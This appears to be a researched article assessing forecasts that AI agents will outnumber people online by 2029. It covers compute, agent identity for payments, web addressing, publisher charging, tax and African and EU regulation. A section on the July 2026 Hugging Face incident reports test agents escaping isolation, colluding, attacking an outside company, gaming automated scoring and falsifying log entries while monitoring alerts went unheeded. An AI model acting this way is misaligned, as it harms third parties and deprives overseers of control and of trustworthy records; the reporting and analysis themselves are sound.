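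But people may want more capable agents than today's. Gundlach and colleagues also found that running frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models grew larger and reasoned at greater length. If each agent needs m times as much chip capacity every year, the number of agents grows by a factor of only g ÷ m each year.

If capacity grows 4.6× a year and the capacity each frontier agent needs stays constant, the number of agents grows from 171 million to 1.9 billion in 1.6 years. If the capacity each agent needs doubles every year, the number of agents grows 2.3× a year and takes 2.9 years to reach 1.9 billion. If it triples every year, that takes 5.6 years. If it grows 4.6× a year, the number of agents doesn't rise, because all the new capacity goes into running better agents.

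There will probably be a relatively small number of expensive agents for difficult work and many more cheap ones for errands. Only the cheap ones could plausibly reach the billions by 2029. The tasks Ngcaba described in East London, booking appointments and managing household money, are mostly errands that cheap agents could handle.

### Buildings and power

Li's totals count chips that manufacturers could ship, and Li and Bye warn that data centre construction and other constraints could delay their use. The power required is one reason to expect delays. AA-AgentPerf found that a GB300 system could run about 61,400 agents per megawatt, according to Wccftech. At that rate:

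1.9 billion agents ÷ 61,400 agents per megawatt ≈ 31,000 megawatts

That is roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. Running frontier models would not reduce the power requirement much, because the same chips would run fewer agents but draw similar power.

If all the chips came into use a year late, every date in the calculation would move back a year, and the crossover would come in the second half of 2030 even in the best frontier case. A more realistic delay would mainly affect the chips shipped last, but those matter most when shipments grow every year. In the cheap-model case, the crossover would still come before the end of 2029 with a one-year delay, at any of the growth rates above.

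### A shortage of computing power

Holding model size fixed, Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the supply of tokens was growing by about 3.4× a year and demand by roughly 10×. At those rates, demand roughly triples relative to supply every year.

The demand figure relies on several indirect measures. Google was processing about ten times as many tokens as a year earlier, and an estimate for all providers together had also grown about tenfold. Epoch AI also calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or the heaviest permitted users at Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With long inputs, the AI chips that existed in late 2025 could supply only 500 million a second.

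Epoch AI calls all of these measures imperfect. They mix small models with large ones, so some of the tenfold growth may have come from small models, which need little computing power per token. But the shortage seems real, since Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November, still describes demand for AI chips as outstripping supply.

In a chip shortage, customers would use nearly all the available slots, so the number of running agents would be close to what the chips allow. A shortage also raises the price of large models, and Epoch AI expects everyday users to respond by switching to smaller ones. Since a chip can run many more agents on a small model, a shortage could increase the number of agents even as it makes the best agents harder to afford.

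The shortage may not last until Ngcaba's deadline. Li and Bye estimate that leading AI developers will earn about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if their revenues keep growing fivefold annually. But at current prices, using 20% of the chips for paid inference would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion, so $1 trillion would pay for only 4–8% of the chips, enough to run about 1 million to 13 million frontier agents.

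Demand for tokens can therefore grow faster than supply today while customers' spending falls short of the revenue the chips could generate in 2027. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will catch up or there will be a glut of agents. A glut would at first leave plenty of hardware for cheap agents, but AI companies would then have little reason to keep buying chips at the current pace, and before 2029 capacity growth could fall well below 4.6× a year.

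## What businesses would have to change

Ngcaba advised businesses at Conext that the pace of AI puts organisations under pressure to "reconsider how they develop, deploy and govern technology". Malinga doesn't report any specific steps he recommended. Ngcaba had been blunter in East London, where Nkhwashu quotes him as saying, "We all have to learn from scratch". He expected agents to strain the frameworks for identity, taxation, liability and labour, and these are a better guide to the practical problems.

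Most of these problems would arise even if agents never outnumbered people, so businesses may have to make many of the changes anyway. For example, a bank needs a policy for the first agent that tries to move a customer's money. A shortage of internet addresses is an exception, because it would take an enormous number of agents to cause one.

### A payment order from an agent

Suppose the man in Durban lets his AI agent pay an R8,000 deposit on the family holiday. TechCentral reported in 2026, from an event held by the South African bank Nedbank, that banks verify customers by their faces, fingerprints and ID numbers, none of which an agent has. David Kerrigan, a technology analyst who consults for Mastercard, said at the event that a bank will process such a payment even though its systems weren't designed to tell the agent from the customer.

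Chipo Mushwana, Nedbank's executive for payments and technology, said a bank would need to know, among other things, when someone created the agent, who owns it, and how long it should exist. The bank would also need to know what the owner has authorised, since permission to book a hotel doesn't allow an agent to withdraw the owner's savings.

Digital signatures could supply much of this. The company that runs the assistant keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software signs each order with the secret key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows which company sent the order and that nobody altered it on the way. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signing web requests, works this way. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted it in September 2026, according to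 Chowdhury.

Web Bot Auth identifies the company but not the customer or the limits of the agent's authority. Chowdhury's own proposal adds a delegation token, a signed permission slip that comes from a service where the user already has an account. A bank could adapt the idea as follows:

| What the bank must know | What would supply it |
|---|---|
| Which company runs the agent | The signature on the order |
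| Whose agent it is | A customer reference in the delegation token |
| What it may do | The token's scope, such as one hotel deposit of up to R8,000 |
| For how long | The token's expiry time |
| Whether the order is a copy of an earlier one | A number that the bank accepts only once |

The token also specifies which company may use it, so a thief who runs agents through another company can't use it. Chowdhury designed it for websites, which would receive a pseudonym instead of the user's name. A bank would instead need a firm link to one account holder.

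Card companies are already building similar systems. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in 2025, issues tokens that tie a card to one agent. In March 2026 the company added Verifiable Intent, a signed record of the cardholder's instructions that both sides can consult in a dispute. Visa has a rival scheme, the Trusted Agent Protocol, and both companies have joined a wider effort to set a standard.

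A signature proves who made a statement, but not that the statement is true or the decision sensible. If the man asks for a refundable room and his assistant books a non-refundable one within the limit, the order passes every check in the table. A record of his instructions would help show that the assistant made the mistake, but somebody still has to bear the loss. Kerrigan said responsibility currently falls mostly on the human user, not on the people who created the AI.

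A second weakness is that credentials may not work across platforms. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, describe the agent identity systems of the large cloud companies as proprietary. Nobody has settled how an agent created on one platform could prove its identity and reputation on another. Until someone does, a bank may have to support a separate system for each major supplier, or turn away customers whose agents come from suppliers it doesn't support.

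Banks usually judge borrowers by regular income, which an entrepreneur who earns money through several agents may not have. Mushwana suggested assessing the borrower's ability to pay at a point in time instead. That would suit a small advance better than a five-year loan, since a business that depends on agents could lose its income as quickly as it gained it.

### Proving that a model is involved

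A valid signature doesn't show that an AI model is involved, because an ordinary script can sign requests too. This matters to websites that welcome agents but don't want automated junk. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, October 2026) proposes a test that would admit agents and stop simpler bots, much as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle on login pages, is meant to admit people and stop programs. The test would look for evidence that a language model is interpreting information, choosing actions or writing responses during the visit.

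The reasoning is that a person gives each visit some attention and an agent uses tokens, while a script can send thousands of submissions for almost nothing. Requiring some work from a model would make junk submissions more expensive to send.

One version of the test is a reading exercise in which the website fills a private template with random names and facts to produce a report of about 820 words, then asks a question about it. The site already has the facts, so it can create the exercise and check the answer in about a third of a millisecond, but the visitor has to understand the text. Xu and Li gave the same 100 questions to eight language models, which answered 772 of 800 correctly, or 96.5%. The weakest model scored 85%. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens per question.

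Two simple scripts scored 21% and 4%. The higher score is a problem if a site allows several attempts, because a script that succeeds 21% of the time has about a 69% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries. Xu and Li suggest filtering out questions that simple scripts can answer, but they didn't test the exercise against an attacker who had collected many examples and worked out the templates.

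The other version observes visitors without questioning them. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to a test shopping site by twelve people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent. They then trained four classifiers on details such as timing, scrolling and mouse movement. The classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks that were not in their training data. All four recognised every human visit, although the test included only 24, from four people. The method is meant to distinguish agents from bots, and all the errors were confusions between those two groups.

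The cost may also be too low to deter anyone. At OpenRouter's price of $0.12 per million tokens, a million reading exercises would cost about $200. The real figure would be higher, because that price mostly reflects stored text, which is cheaper, but a determined spammer could still afford it. Xu and Li also acknowledge that a visitor could use a model to pass one test and a script for everything afterwards. More frequent tests would prevent this, but they would also burden honest agents.

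Proof-of-Agentness would not help the bank much, because it does not show who owns the agent or what the agent is authorized to do. It would not help count agents either, because one agent can pass any number of tests.

### Addresses for a trillion agents

Ngcaba's "trillions" would matter more for addressing. Computers on the internet find each other by numerical addresses, and Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrade or Switch*, calculated what it would take to give each agent its own. Under IPv4, the older of the two address systems in use, leasing an address costs about $0.40 a month:

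1 trillion agents × $0.40 ≈ $400 billion a month

Businesses could not buy a separate IPv4 address for each of a trillion agents, because IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses, or one for every 230 agents. The routers that pass traffic between networks would also fail if each agent had its own route, because each router's table would grow from about a million entries to a trillion. Raskar and colleagues estimate that every core router would need tens of terabytes of very fast memory.

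The newer system, IPv6, has 2^128 addresses, far more than anyone could use, but the routing problem remains if each agent has its own entry in the table. Based on Raskar and colleagues' figure of a million existing entries, adding a billion agents would enlarge the table a thousandfold, not a millionfold as they write. Phones and cloud servers also change their IPv6 addresses as often as every hour, and an address can't be used to prove who owns an agent.

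These calculations are correct for a design that gives every agent its own address, but nobody needs to adopt that design. Homes and phone networks already share addresses among many devices, which is how 6.3 billion internet users manage with 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. Routers save space by storing one entry for a whole block of addresses. The holiday assistant contacts hotels and waits for their replies, so it can share its host's address with thousands of other agents. The difficulty is greatest for agents that strangers must be able to contact directly, particularly if those agents move from one host to another.

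Raskar and colleagues compare several ways to make such agents reachable:

| Approach | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A hosting platform gives each agent a name under its own web address | Works with existing technology | The platform can observe and slow the agent's traffic, and the agent can't easily leave |
| Engineers extend the existing system of domain names | Compatible with current browsers and firewalls; perhaps 12–18 months to introduce | Some networks may keep outdated records for a day or two |
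| Each agent has a permanent cryptographic identifier, and a registry lists its current location | The identity survives a move, and others can learn quickly if someone revokes it | Needs a new lookup system, perhaps 3–5 years away, and more than 150 identifier schemes already compete |
| Central registries cover high-trust agents, and a looser network covers the rest | Reserves the strictest checks for the agents that need them | Needs gateways between the two systems |

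Raskar and colleagues made those estimates in 2025, so an entirely new system might not be ready until about Ngcaba's deadline. Most businesses will probably start with the first approach because it requires no agreement with anyone else, but they may then find it hard to change platforms.

Existing registries hold far fewer than a trillion addresses. Dey and Viradecha studied Agentverse, which they consider one of the most complete platforms of its kind, and its registry listed just over 36,000 agents in early 2026. When they tested its roughly 204 documented functions, only 29 worked fully with a standard access key, so the platform needs to finish its software before it needs a trillion addresses.

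### Charging a reader that ignores advertising

Publishers face a more urgent problem. They have long let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent them visitors, who looked at advertisements, clicked on shopping links or bought subscriptions. If an agent reads an article and gives its user a two-line answer, nobody sees the advertisements and the publisher earns nothing from the visit, although it still has to pay for the writing and the server.

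AI summaries in search results give an early sign of how this might affect income. Chowdhury cites a Pew Research Center study that recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15% when none did. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and they may appear more often for questions with short answers.

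According to Cloudflare, in mid-2026 Google's crawlers requested about five pages for every visitor Google sent to a website. The figure was about 190 for Perplexity, an AI search company, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and just under 2,000 for Anthropic. These ratios somewhat exaggerate the loss of visitors, because visits from mobile apps often arrive without a record of where they came from. The ratios also include crawling for AI training, which was never likely to bring visitors to the websites.

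Shops are less exposed than publishers, because an agent might compare twenty retailers without looking at any advertisements and still buy from one of them. But it would be a less loyal customer than a person. Kerrigan expects agents to look for the cheapest way to pay for every purchase, so a bank that has spent years persuading people to use its card first could lose the transaction over a small discount.

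The obvious alternative to advertising is to charge for access. Cloudflare has offered this in a private trial called Pay Per Crawl since July 2025. A website can allow, block or charge each AI crawler that Cloudflare recognises. A crawler that hasn't paid receives the web's standard "payment required" response instead of the page, and Cloudflare handles the payments. A year later the company began to change the scheme so that publishers are paid when their work appears in an answer, because the number of pages fetched was a poor measure of value. In the same month it announced that new sites would block training crawlers and agents from pages with advertising by default from 15 September 2026.

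The charging system works only for websites that route their traffic through Cloudflare. Chowdhury's "terms.txt", published in September 2026, would let any website set its own prices. The site would publish a text file that lists, for each section and each purpose, whether access is free, forbidden or for sale. In his example, a request to use an ordinary article for AI training costs $0.002, and an agent's request for a premium article costs $0.01.

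An agent reads the file first, then sends its request with a signature, a declared purpose and a payment voucher. If its user has a subscription, the agent adds a delegation token as proof. The website checks these and either returns the page with a signed receipt or refuses and states the price. Both sides then have the same record of what the agent took and on what terms.

At $0.01 a page, an assistant that opens 20 pages to choose a washing machine would spend 20 cents. The average agent request on OpenRouter cost about one cent in tokens, so the charge would roughly double the cost of a request that opened one paid page. Users might accept the extra cost for a large purchase, but developers would have a strong reason to make agents read fewer pages.

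The added delay seems manageable. Chowdhury's prototype added between 0.20 and 0.65 milliseconds to each request, though he measured this on a single machine and not over the internet. Enforcement is the larger weakness. The system can't force a scraper to sign its requests, so sites would still have to catch undeclared visitors by fingerprinting them. It also can't detect when a company pays to use an article to answer one question and then trains a model on it.

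Critics might also object that prices would close off the open web. Chowdhury answers that publishers are already closing it, because a file that can only allow or forbid crawlers often shuts out archives and researchers along with commercial ones. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that publishers would use a more precise tool to let archives and researchers in. As a practical test, he proposes that if sites that adopt his idea see no change in AI companies' behaviour within a year, the incentive to behave better must come from something else.

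### Salaries and taxes

Taxation and labour, two more of the frameworks on Ngcaba's list, are closely connected. Johan van Zyl, chief operating officer of Risk X Group, describes the link in *The fiscal scissors* (2026), an opinion piece that a security company issued. He writes that when an agent replaces an employee, the state loses income tax, payroll levies and part of the value-added tax on what that employee would have bought. It may also have to pay for benefits or retraining. He expects the effect to be worst in countries with few taxpayers and high unemployment, such as South Africa.

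The effect on tax revenue depends on how many salaries disappear, which may have little to do with the number of agents. The money businesses save becomes profit, lower prices or a fee to an AI company, and governments tax some of it. But if the AI company is in California, South Africa may collect little tax on the fee.

A "robot tax" is the best-known remedy. An article on the legal news site Mondaq calls the phrase unhelpful and says the real issue is whether companies that cut staff through automation should keep tax deductions that suited a more labour-intensive economy. It finds no clear answer and no global consensus. A tax on each agent would be particularly easy to avoid, since a company could rewrite 20 sub-agents as one without changing the work they do.

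### Many agents acting together

Businesses may find it hardest to decide who is responsible for agents that influence one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human directing them to. The evaluation organisation METR investigated, with help from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

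OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Yet about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for ways to cheat the automated scoring. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They were most concerned about a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

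Together, the agents did things they probably could not have done alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients passed parts of them on to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of 533 agents active in the shared channel before the attack quickly joined in, even though agents recognised that it was outside their assignment.

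OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents adopting goals from one another. In one case, an agent hesitated over an action it considered unauthorised, and another told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. A company that tests its agents one at a time could easily miss this behaviour.

The incident also makes it harder to rely on records when assigning responsibility. Wijk and colleagues found entries falsified by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The cases they found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Still, a business that plans to use its agents' logs to settle disputes needs to keep those logs where the agents can't reach them.

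People missed chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one internal team noticed the unauthorised communication about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the communication was.

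OpenAI has since promised stricter isolation, less internet access for agents under test and much more computing power for monitoring their reasoning. These measures address real causes, but the June alert shows that monitoring does little good if nobody acts on what it finds.

METR also wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its root causes, which it estimates could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. For its narrower investigation of the July attack, three people spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free AI credits. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details, although the investigators say it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. Few ordinary businesses could afford that much scrutiny after every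 incident.

This was an unusual setting, with reduced safeguards and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so it is a poor guide to how often a company's scheduling assistants will misbehave. But the danger arose with only 700 agents, because they could communicate and persist, so a business could face it long before agents outnumber people anywhere.

### Agents that companies have lost track of

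A more basic problem is that many companies don't know what agents they run. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes computer security, reported in April that 82% of organisations it surveyed had unknown AI agents in their systems, and that 65% reported an incident involving an agent in the past year. The survey sampled 418 IT and security professionals, and the security company Token Security commissioned it, according to The Paypers.

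Companies also struggle to tell agents from staff. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) cites another of the alliance's surveys, in which 43% of 228 respondents said their organisations let agents use shared accounts and 31% said agents sometimes operate under a human user's identity. If a payment goes wrong under these arrangements, the log may show only an employee's name.

The alliance's headline from that survey was that 68% "can't clearly distinguish" what agents do from what people do. Security Point Break gives the answer as "cannot very clearly distinguish", which is milder and may include people who can usually tell. Estimates of incidents also vary. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 47% of respondents had experienced one, well below 65%. Security companies that sell products for these problems sponsored at least two of the surveys, so the exact percentages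 deserve some caution.

The usual remedy is an inventory that lists each agent, its owner, its location, the systems it can reach and the credentials it holds. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, only 21% of organisations keep an inventory that updates in real time, and another 32% rely on records that don't. 28% can reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments. Even a good inventory goes out of date quickly if employees can create agents without asking anyone, and short-lived sub-agents may start and finish between updates.

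A company can list the agents it sets up itself. Nedbank, for example, says it has more than 2,000 in internal use. But the survey results suggest that a worldwide count in 2029 could not rely on adding up companies' own lists. It would miss unregistered agents, and it might count some of those using an employee's login as people.

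## What governments would have to change

Companies can list their own agents and check digital signatures, but only governments can decide who must pay when an agent does damage. At Conext, Ngcaba advised African governments to rely less on legislation. As Malinga reports it, his argument has four steps:

1. AI is changing too quickly for governments to respond in the usual way.
2. Europe tends to regulate technologies before it has fully developed them.
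3. African governments should therefore avoid simply copying rules from elsewhere, and frameworks may adapt better than rules written into law.
4. They should think about how to support the people and businesses building AI, and not focus primarily on regulation.

Ngcaba also acknowledged that AI safety is a critical concern and said that the weaponisation of AI worries "some of us". Some people want treaties like those on nuclear weapons, negotiated through bodies such as the United Nations, but he was "not sure how that would work". Such treaties would be hard to reconcile with the third step, because a treaty is even harder to amend than a national law.

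### What European law requires of agents

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is presumably the main law Ngcaba had in mind. It has no separate category for agents. A company's duties depend on what its system does and how capable the underlying model is.

| Situation | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deals directly with people | Tell them they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
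| An agent does high-risk work, such as screening job applicants | Manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and ensure accuracy | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| An agent is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device | The same high-risk duties | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| The agent's model poses "systemic risk" | Assess and reduce the model's risks | 2 August 2025 |

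The notice must appear at the start of the first interaction, according to AAIF, the industry foundation that looks after MCP. An agent that talks only to other machines doesn't have to give one. If the holiday assistant in Durban served a European customer, it would have to give a notice to a hotel receptionist but not to the hotel's booking software. Booking holidays isn't on the high-risk list, so most of the errands Ngcaba describes would avoid the Act's heaviest duties.

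The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Agents fit the rules for these uses poorly. For example, a hiring agent that keeps notes on which candidates managers preferred may, within a month, rank applicants differently from the version its maker tested. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls this behavioural drift and concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace it. The paper recommends that providers start with an exhaustive inventory of what the agent does, which systems and data it accesses, and whom it affects. Many companies can't yet produce even a list of their agents.

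The European Commission says autonomy and tool use can determine whether it classifies an agent's underlying model as a systemic risk. It calls its regulatory thinking about agents "only preliminary at this stage".

### The sixteen-month postponement

The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies had some warning because the EU had agreed on the delay in principle on 7 May, but the original deadline remained law until the amendment took effect.

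The timeline of the EU's AI Act supports Ngcaba's point about speed. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, and the first high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after that proposal. If an African government began a similar law today and moved at the same pace, its main duties would apply in mid-2033, several years after Ngcaba expects agents to outnumber people online.

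However, the reason for the delay weakens his case for frameworks. The technical standards and guidance that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready in time. Those are the adaptable parts of the system, which experts can revise without a new law. A government that adopted a framework instead of an Act would still need someone to write the standards and guidance.

Old laws can also cover new technology if regulators explain how they apply. In February 2026 Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on how the EU's 2016 general privacy law applies to agents, according to a Substack post by Adam Leon Smith, also called *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The Omnibus did not suspend the whole AI Act. It added new prohibited practices, as the law firm Cooley notes, and the National Law Review warns companies against treating it as a broad pause.

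Ngcaba's second step, that Europe regulates before it develops, is partly right. Agents that book and pay for things arrived after the Commission had drafted the Act. But banks were already using software to score borrowers, and employers to sort applications, so much of the high-risk list covers uses that existed. If he means that such rules explain why Europe trails the US and China in AI, the high-risk duties can't account for much of the gap, because no company has yet had to meet them, though the prospect of them may have put off some investors.

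African companies can't avoid the Act entirely, whatever their own governments decide. Cooley points out that it applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. A Cape Town start-up that sells a hiring agent to a Dutch employer will have to comply.

### South Africa's attempt without legislation

South Africa chose an approach close to Ngcaba's a year before his talk. "We are not going to go for legislation at all with this policy," said Dumisani Sondlo, the communications department's AI policy lead, according to Daily Maverick (2025). The policy would instead offer each sector options for managing risk.

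The South African government's *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, published for comment on 10 April 2026, planned regulatory requirements for high-risk uses in 2026/27 and draft requirements for medium- and low-risk uses in the same year. Its sorting of uses by risk resembles the European approach. The draft also proposed seven new institutions, including an AI commission, an ethics board and a safety institute, according to TechCentral.

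South Africa's draft AI policy lasted sixteen days. News24 found that several of the academic journals it cited did not exist, and the references appeared to have been invented by AI. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026). A notice in the Government Gazette formalised the withdrawal on 12 June (ITWeb, *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026).

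Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* that in July the government switched to providing guidelines and leaving individual sectors to write their own AI strategies. The withdrawn draft had already included sector strategies, so "radical" may be a little strong. Still, the new plan is closer to what Ngcaba prefers, because a banking regulator could revise its own strategy without waiting for a national one.

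On the day that report appeared, Khusela Sangoni-Diko, who chairs Parliament's communications committee, made a similar argument about speed. "AI does not evolve in legislative cycles; it evolves continuously," she told a symposium (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime*). Ngcaba treats regulation mainly as competing with building, but she called good governance a precondition for innovation because investors and citizens need confidence in the rules. She thinks South Africa's existing regulators are sufficient if they coordinate better.

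She also said that only 33 of 178 countries have passed AI legislation, most of them in the EU. If that count includes all 27 EU members, only six countries outside the EU have passed such laws. An African government that declines to pass an AI law would be in the majority.

South Africa's new draft AI policy keeps being delayed. In May, the government aimed to publish it in January 2027 (Reuters, *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal*, 2026). By late October, the draft was due before cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026). In November, the officials rewriting it told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them. By then, the MPs' committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act (TechCentral, *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South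 Africa's AI policy*, 2026).

The policy was supposed to avoid the slowness of legislation. It had finished an early round of government approvals by October 2025, but it will probably not reach the public again before March 2027. The invented references that contributed to the delay were an unusual misfortune. Parliament is now considering the kind of law that Sondlo had ruled out.

Existing law covers some of what agents do. ITWeb lists the Cybercrimes Act, the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), which restricts certain fully automated decisions about people, and the Employment Equity Act, which is relevant to hiring by algorithm.

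Other African governments are taking the approach Ngcaba warns against. A Nigerian bill inspired by the EU's AI Act would require licences, audits and annual impact assessments for high-risk systems, according to TechCabal's *South Africa chose flexibility over control in its new AI policy* (2026). Kenya's bill also sorts systems by risk and would make non-consensual deepfakes a crime, but it leaves room for experiment through regulatory sandboxes, in which start-ups can test products under lighter supervision.

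### Who pays for the damage

The main objection to voluntary frameworks is that they bind no one and may leave people who are harmed without a remedy. Suppose a company's agent deletes a small shop's customer database. If a law required the company to keep backups or limit the agent's access, the shop could sue the company for breaking it. If the company had only ignored a voluntary guideline, the shop would usually have to prove that the company was careless and that this caused the loss. Much of the evidence would be in the company's logs.

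Voluntary standards have some value in such a case because a court may treat them as evidence of what a careful company does. But the shop would still have to obtain the logs and pay for its lawyer.

Even very reliable agents would cause many disputes if Ngcaba is right about their number. If each of the 6.9 billion internet users expected in 2029 had one agent that ran one errand a day, an error rate of one in a million would produce 6,900 harmful errands daily.

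The EU is making some of these claims easier. Smith writes that its revised Product Liability Directive introduces strict liability for defective AI systems from late 2026. A claimant will then have to prove a defect and the damage it caused, but not carelessness. Failing the AI Act's accuracy requirement would be strong evidence of a defect. Postponing the Act's high-risk duties therefore also postpones some of the help they would give to claimants.

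The directive lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it excludes businesses and people whose loss is purely financial. Neither the shop nor the man whose assistant booked a non-refundable room could therefore use it.

South Africa has a narrower form of strict liability in POPIA, which lets people claim damages for certain misuses of their personal information without proving intent or negligence. The withdrawn draft policy also proposed an "AI Insurance Superfund". A fund of that kind might pay victims when nobody can establish who was at fault.

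### The call for jail time

Two weeks before it covered Ngcaba's talk, ITWeb published Mawson (2026), *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. The call for jail comes from one person, Arthur Goldstuck, who runs the South African technology research company World Wide Worx. He compared AI companies policing themselves to a wolf guarding a henhouse and said workable guardrails must "come with serious consequences, like jail time". In the remarks Mawson quotes, Goldstuck does not define an offence or say whether engineers, executives or customers should face trial.

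The article also quotes Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, who said developers that fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models "can and should be held legally accountable". He did not mention prison. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI and joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate large AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported that in November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

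Prosecutors would find it hard to do what Goldstuck wants under current law. AP's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that some legal experts expect an extremely high burden in any criminal case, because the agents acted autonomously and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to break into other networks. FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would limit itself to models built to commit a crime, which would apparently exclude the Hugging Face attack. South Africa's Cybercrimes Act poses a similar obstacle because it punishes only intentional unlawful access.

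Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, suggested a different test to AP. Someone who leaves their tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does, even if they didn't intend it. Under this test, a company's responsibility for its agents would depend on what it knew about the danger and what guardrails it built. A criminal law based on this test would have to punish recklessness or serious negligence. Legislators would have to define how much testing and isolation is enough, which would again mean writing detailed technical rules for a fast-changing technology.

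The threat of jail might also discourage companies from reporting incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, but an executive who faced prison would have a reason to stay quiet. A government could respond by requiring disclosure. The public record is already sparse. Mawson reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 incidents since 2022, while OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms.

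Fines and lawsuits are less likely to silence people, but the largest AI companies may be able to absorb them. OpenAI and Anthropic have called for greater oversight, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking to be exempted from liability, which he opposed.

### Agents that run on another continent

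African governments also face the difficulty that most of the agents their citizens use will probably run elsewhere. Africa has about a fifth of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity. ITU put internet use in 2024 at 38% of Africans, and only 23% in rural Africa, compared with 68% of people worldwide. These figures come from *UN Dialogue on AI will write rules, Africa cannot be a spectator* (Geness, 2026), an opinion piece by an executive who handles government affairs in Africa for the software company SAP. ITU's newer worldwide figure of 76% isn't comparable with the older African one.

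Africa's share of internet users follows from its share of the population:

20% × 38% ÷ 68% ≈ 11%

If Africans used agents as much as other internet users do, they would account for about 11% of the world's demand. Assuming that agents need data-centre capacity in proportion to their use, more than 90% of the agents working for Africans would have to run on other continents, because local data centres could not meet the demand. If Africans used agents half as much, more than 80% would still run abroad.

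Distance barely slows an agent, because a message from Johannesburg to Europe and back takes a fraction of a second, far less than the usual gap between an agent's requests. Foreigners' agents will also visit African websites, such as a German family's assistant comparing hotels in Zanzibar.

A government can inspect a data centre within its borders, demand its logs or order it to shut down an agent. If the agent runs in Virginia, a South African court may need help from American authorities to do the same. This weakens both laws aimed at the companies that run agents and voluntary frameworks, which a foreign company has even less reason to follow.

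Governments keep more control where agents deal with local businesses. South Africa's Reserve Bank could, for example, bar banks from carrying out an agent's payment order unless they can verify the agent's owner and spending limit. A foreign agent would have to meet the same condition to spend money from a South African account. The Reserve Bank could update the technical details as signing schemes improve, while the duty on banks stayed binding. This would combine the flexibility Ngcaba wants with an enforceable rule, and it fits the sector-by-sector plan of July 2026.

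Governments also have power over AI companies because they control access to their markets. AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act partly because they want European customers, but few African countries could demand the same compliance alone. Geness argues that Africa's 54 nations should align where they can "rather than negotiating as 54 separate voices".

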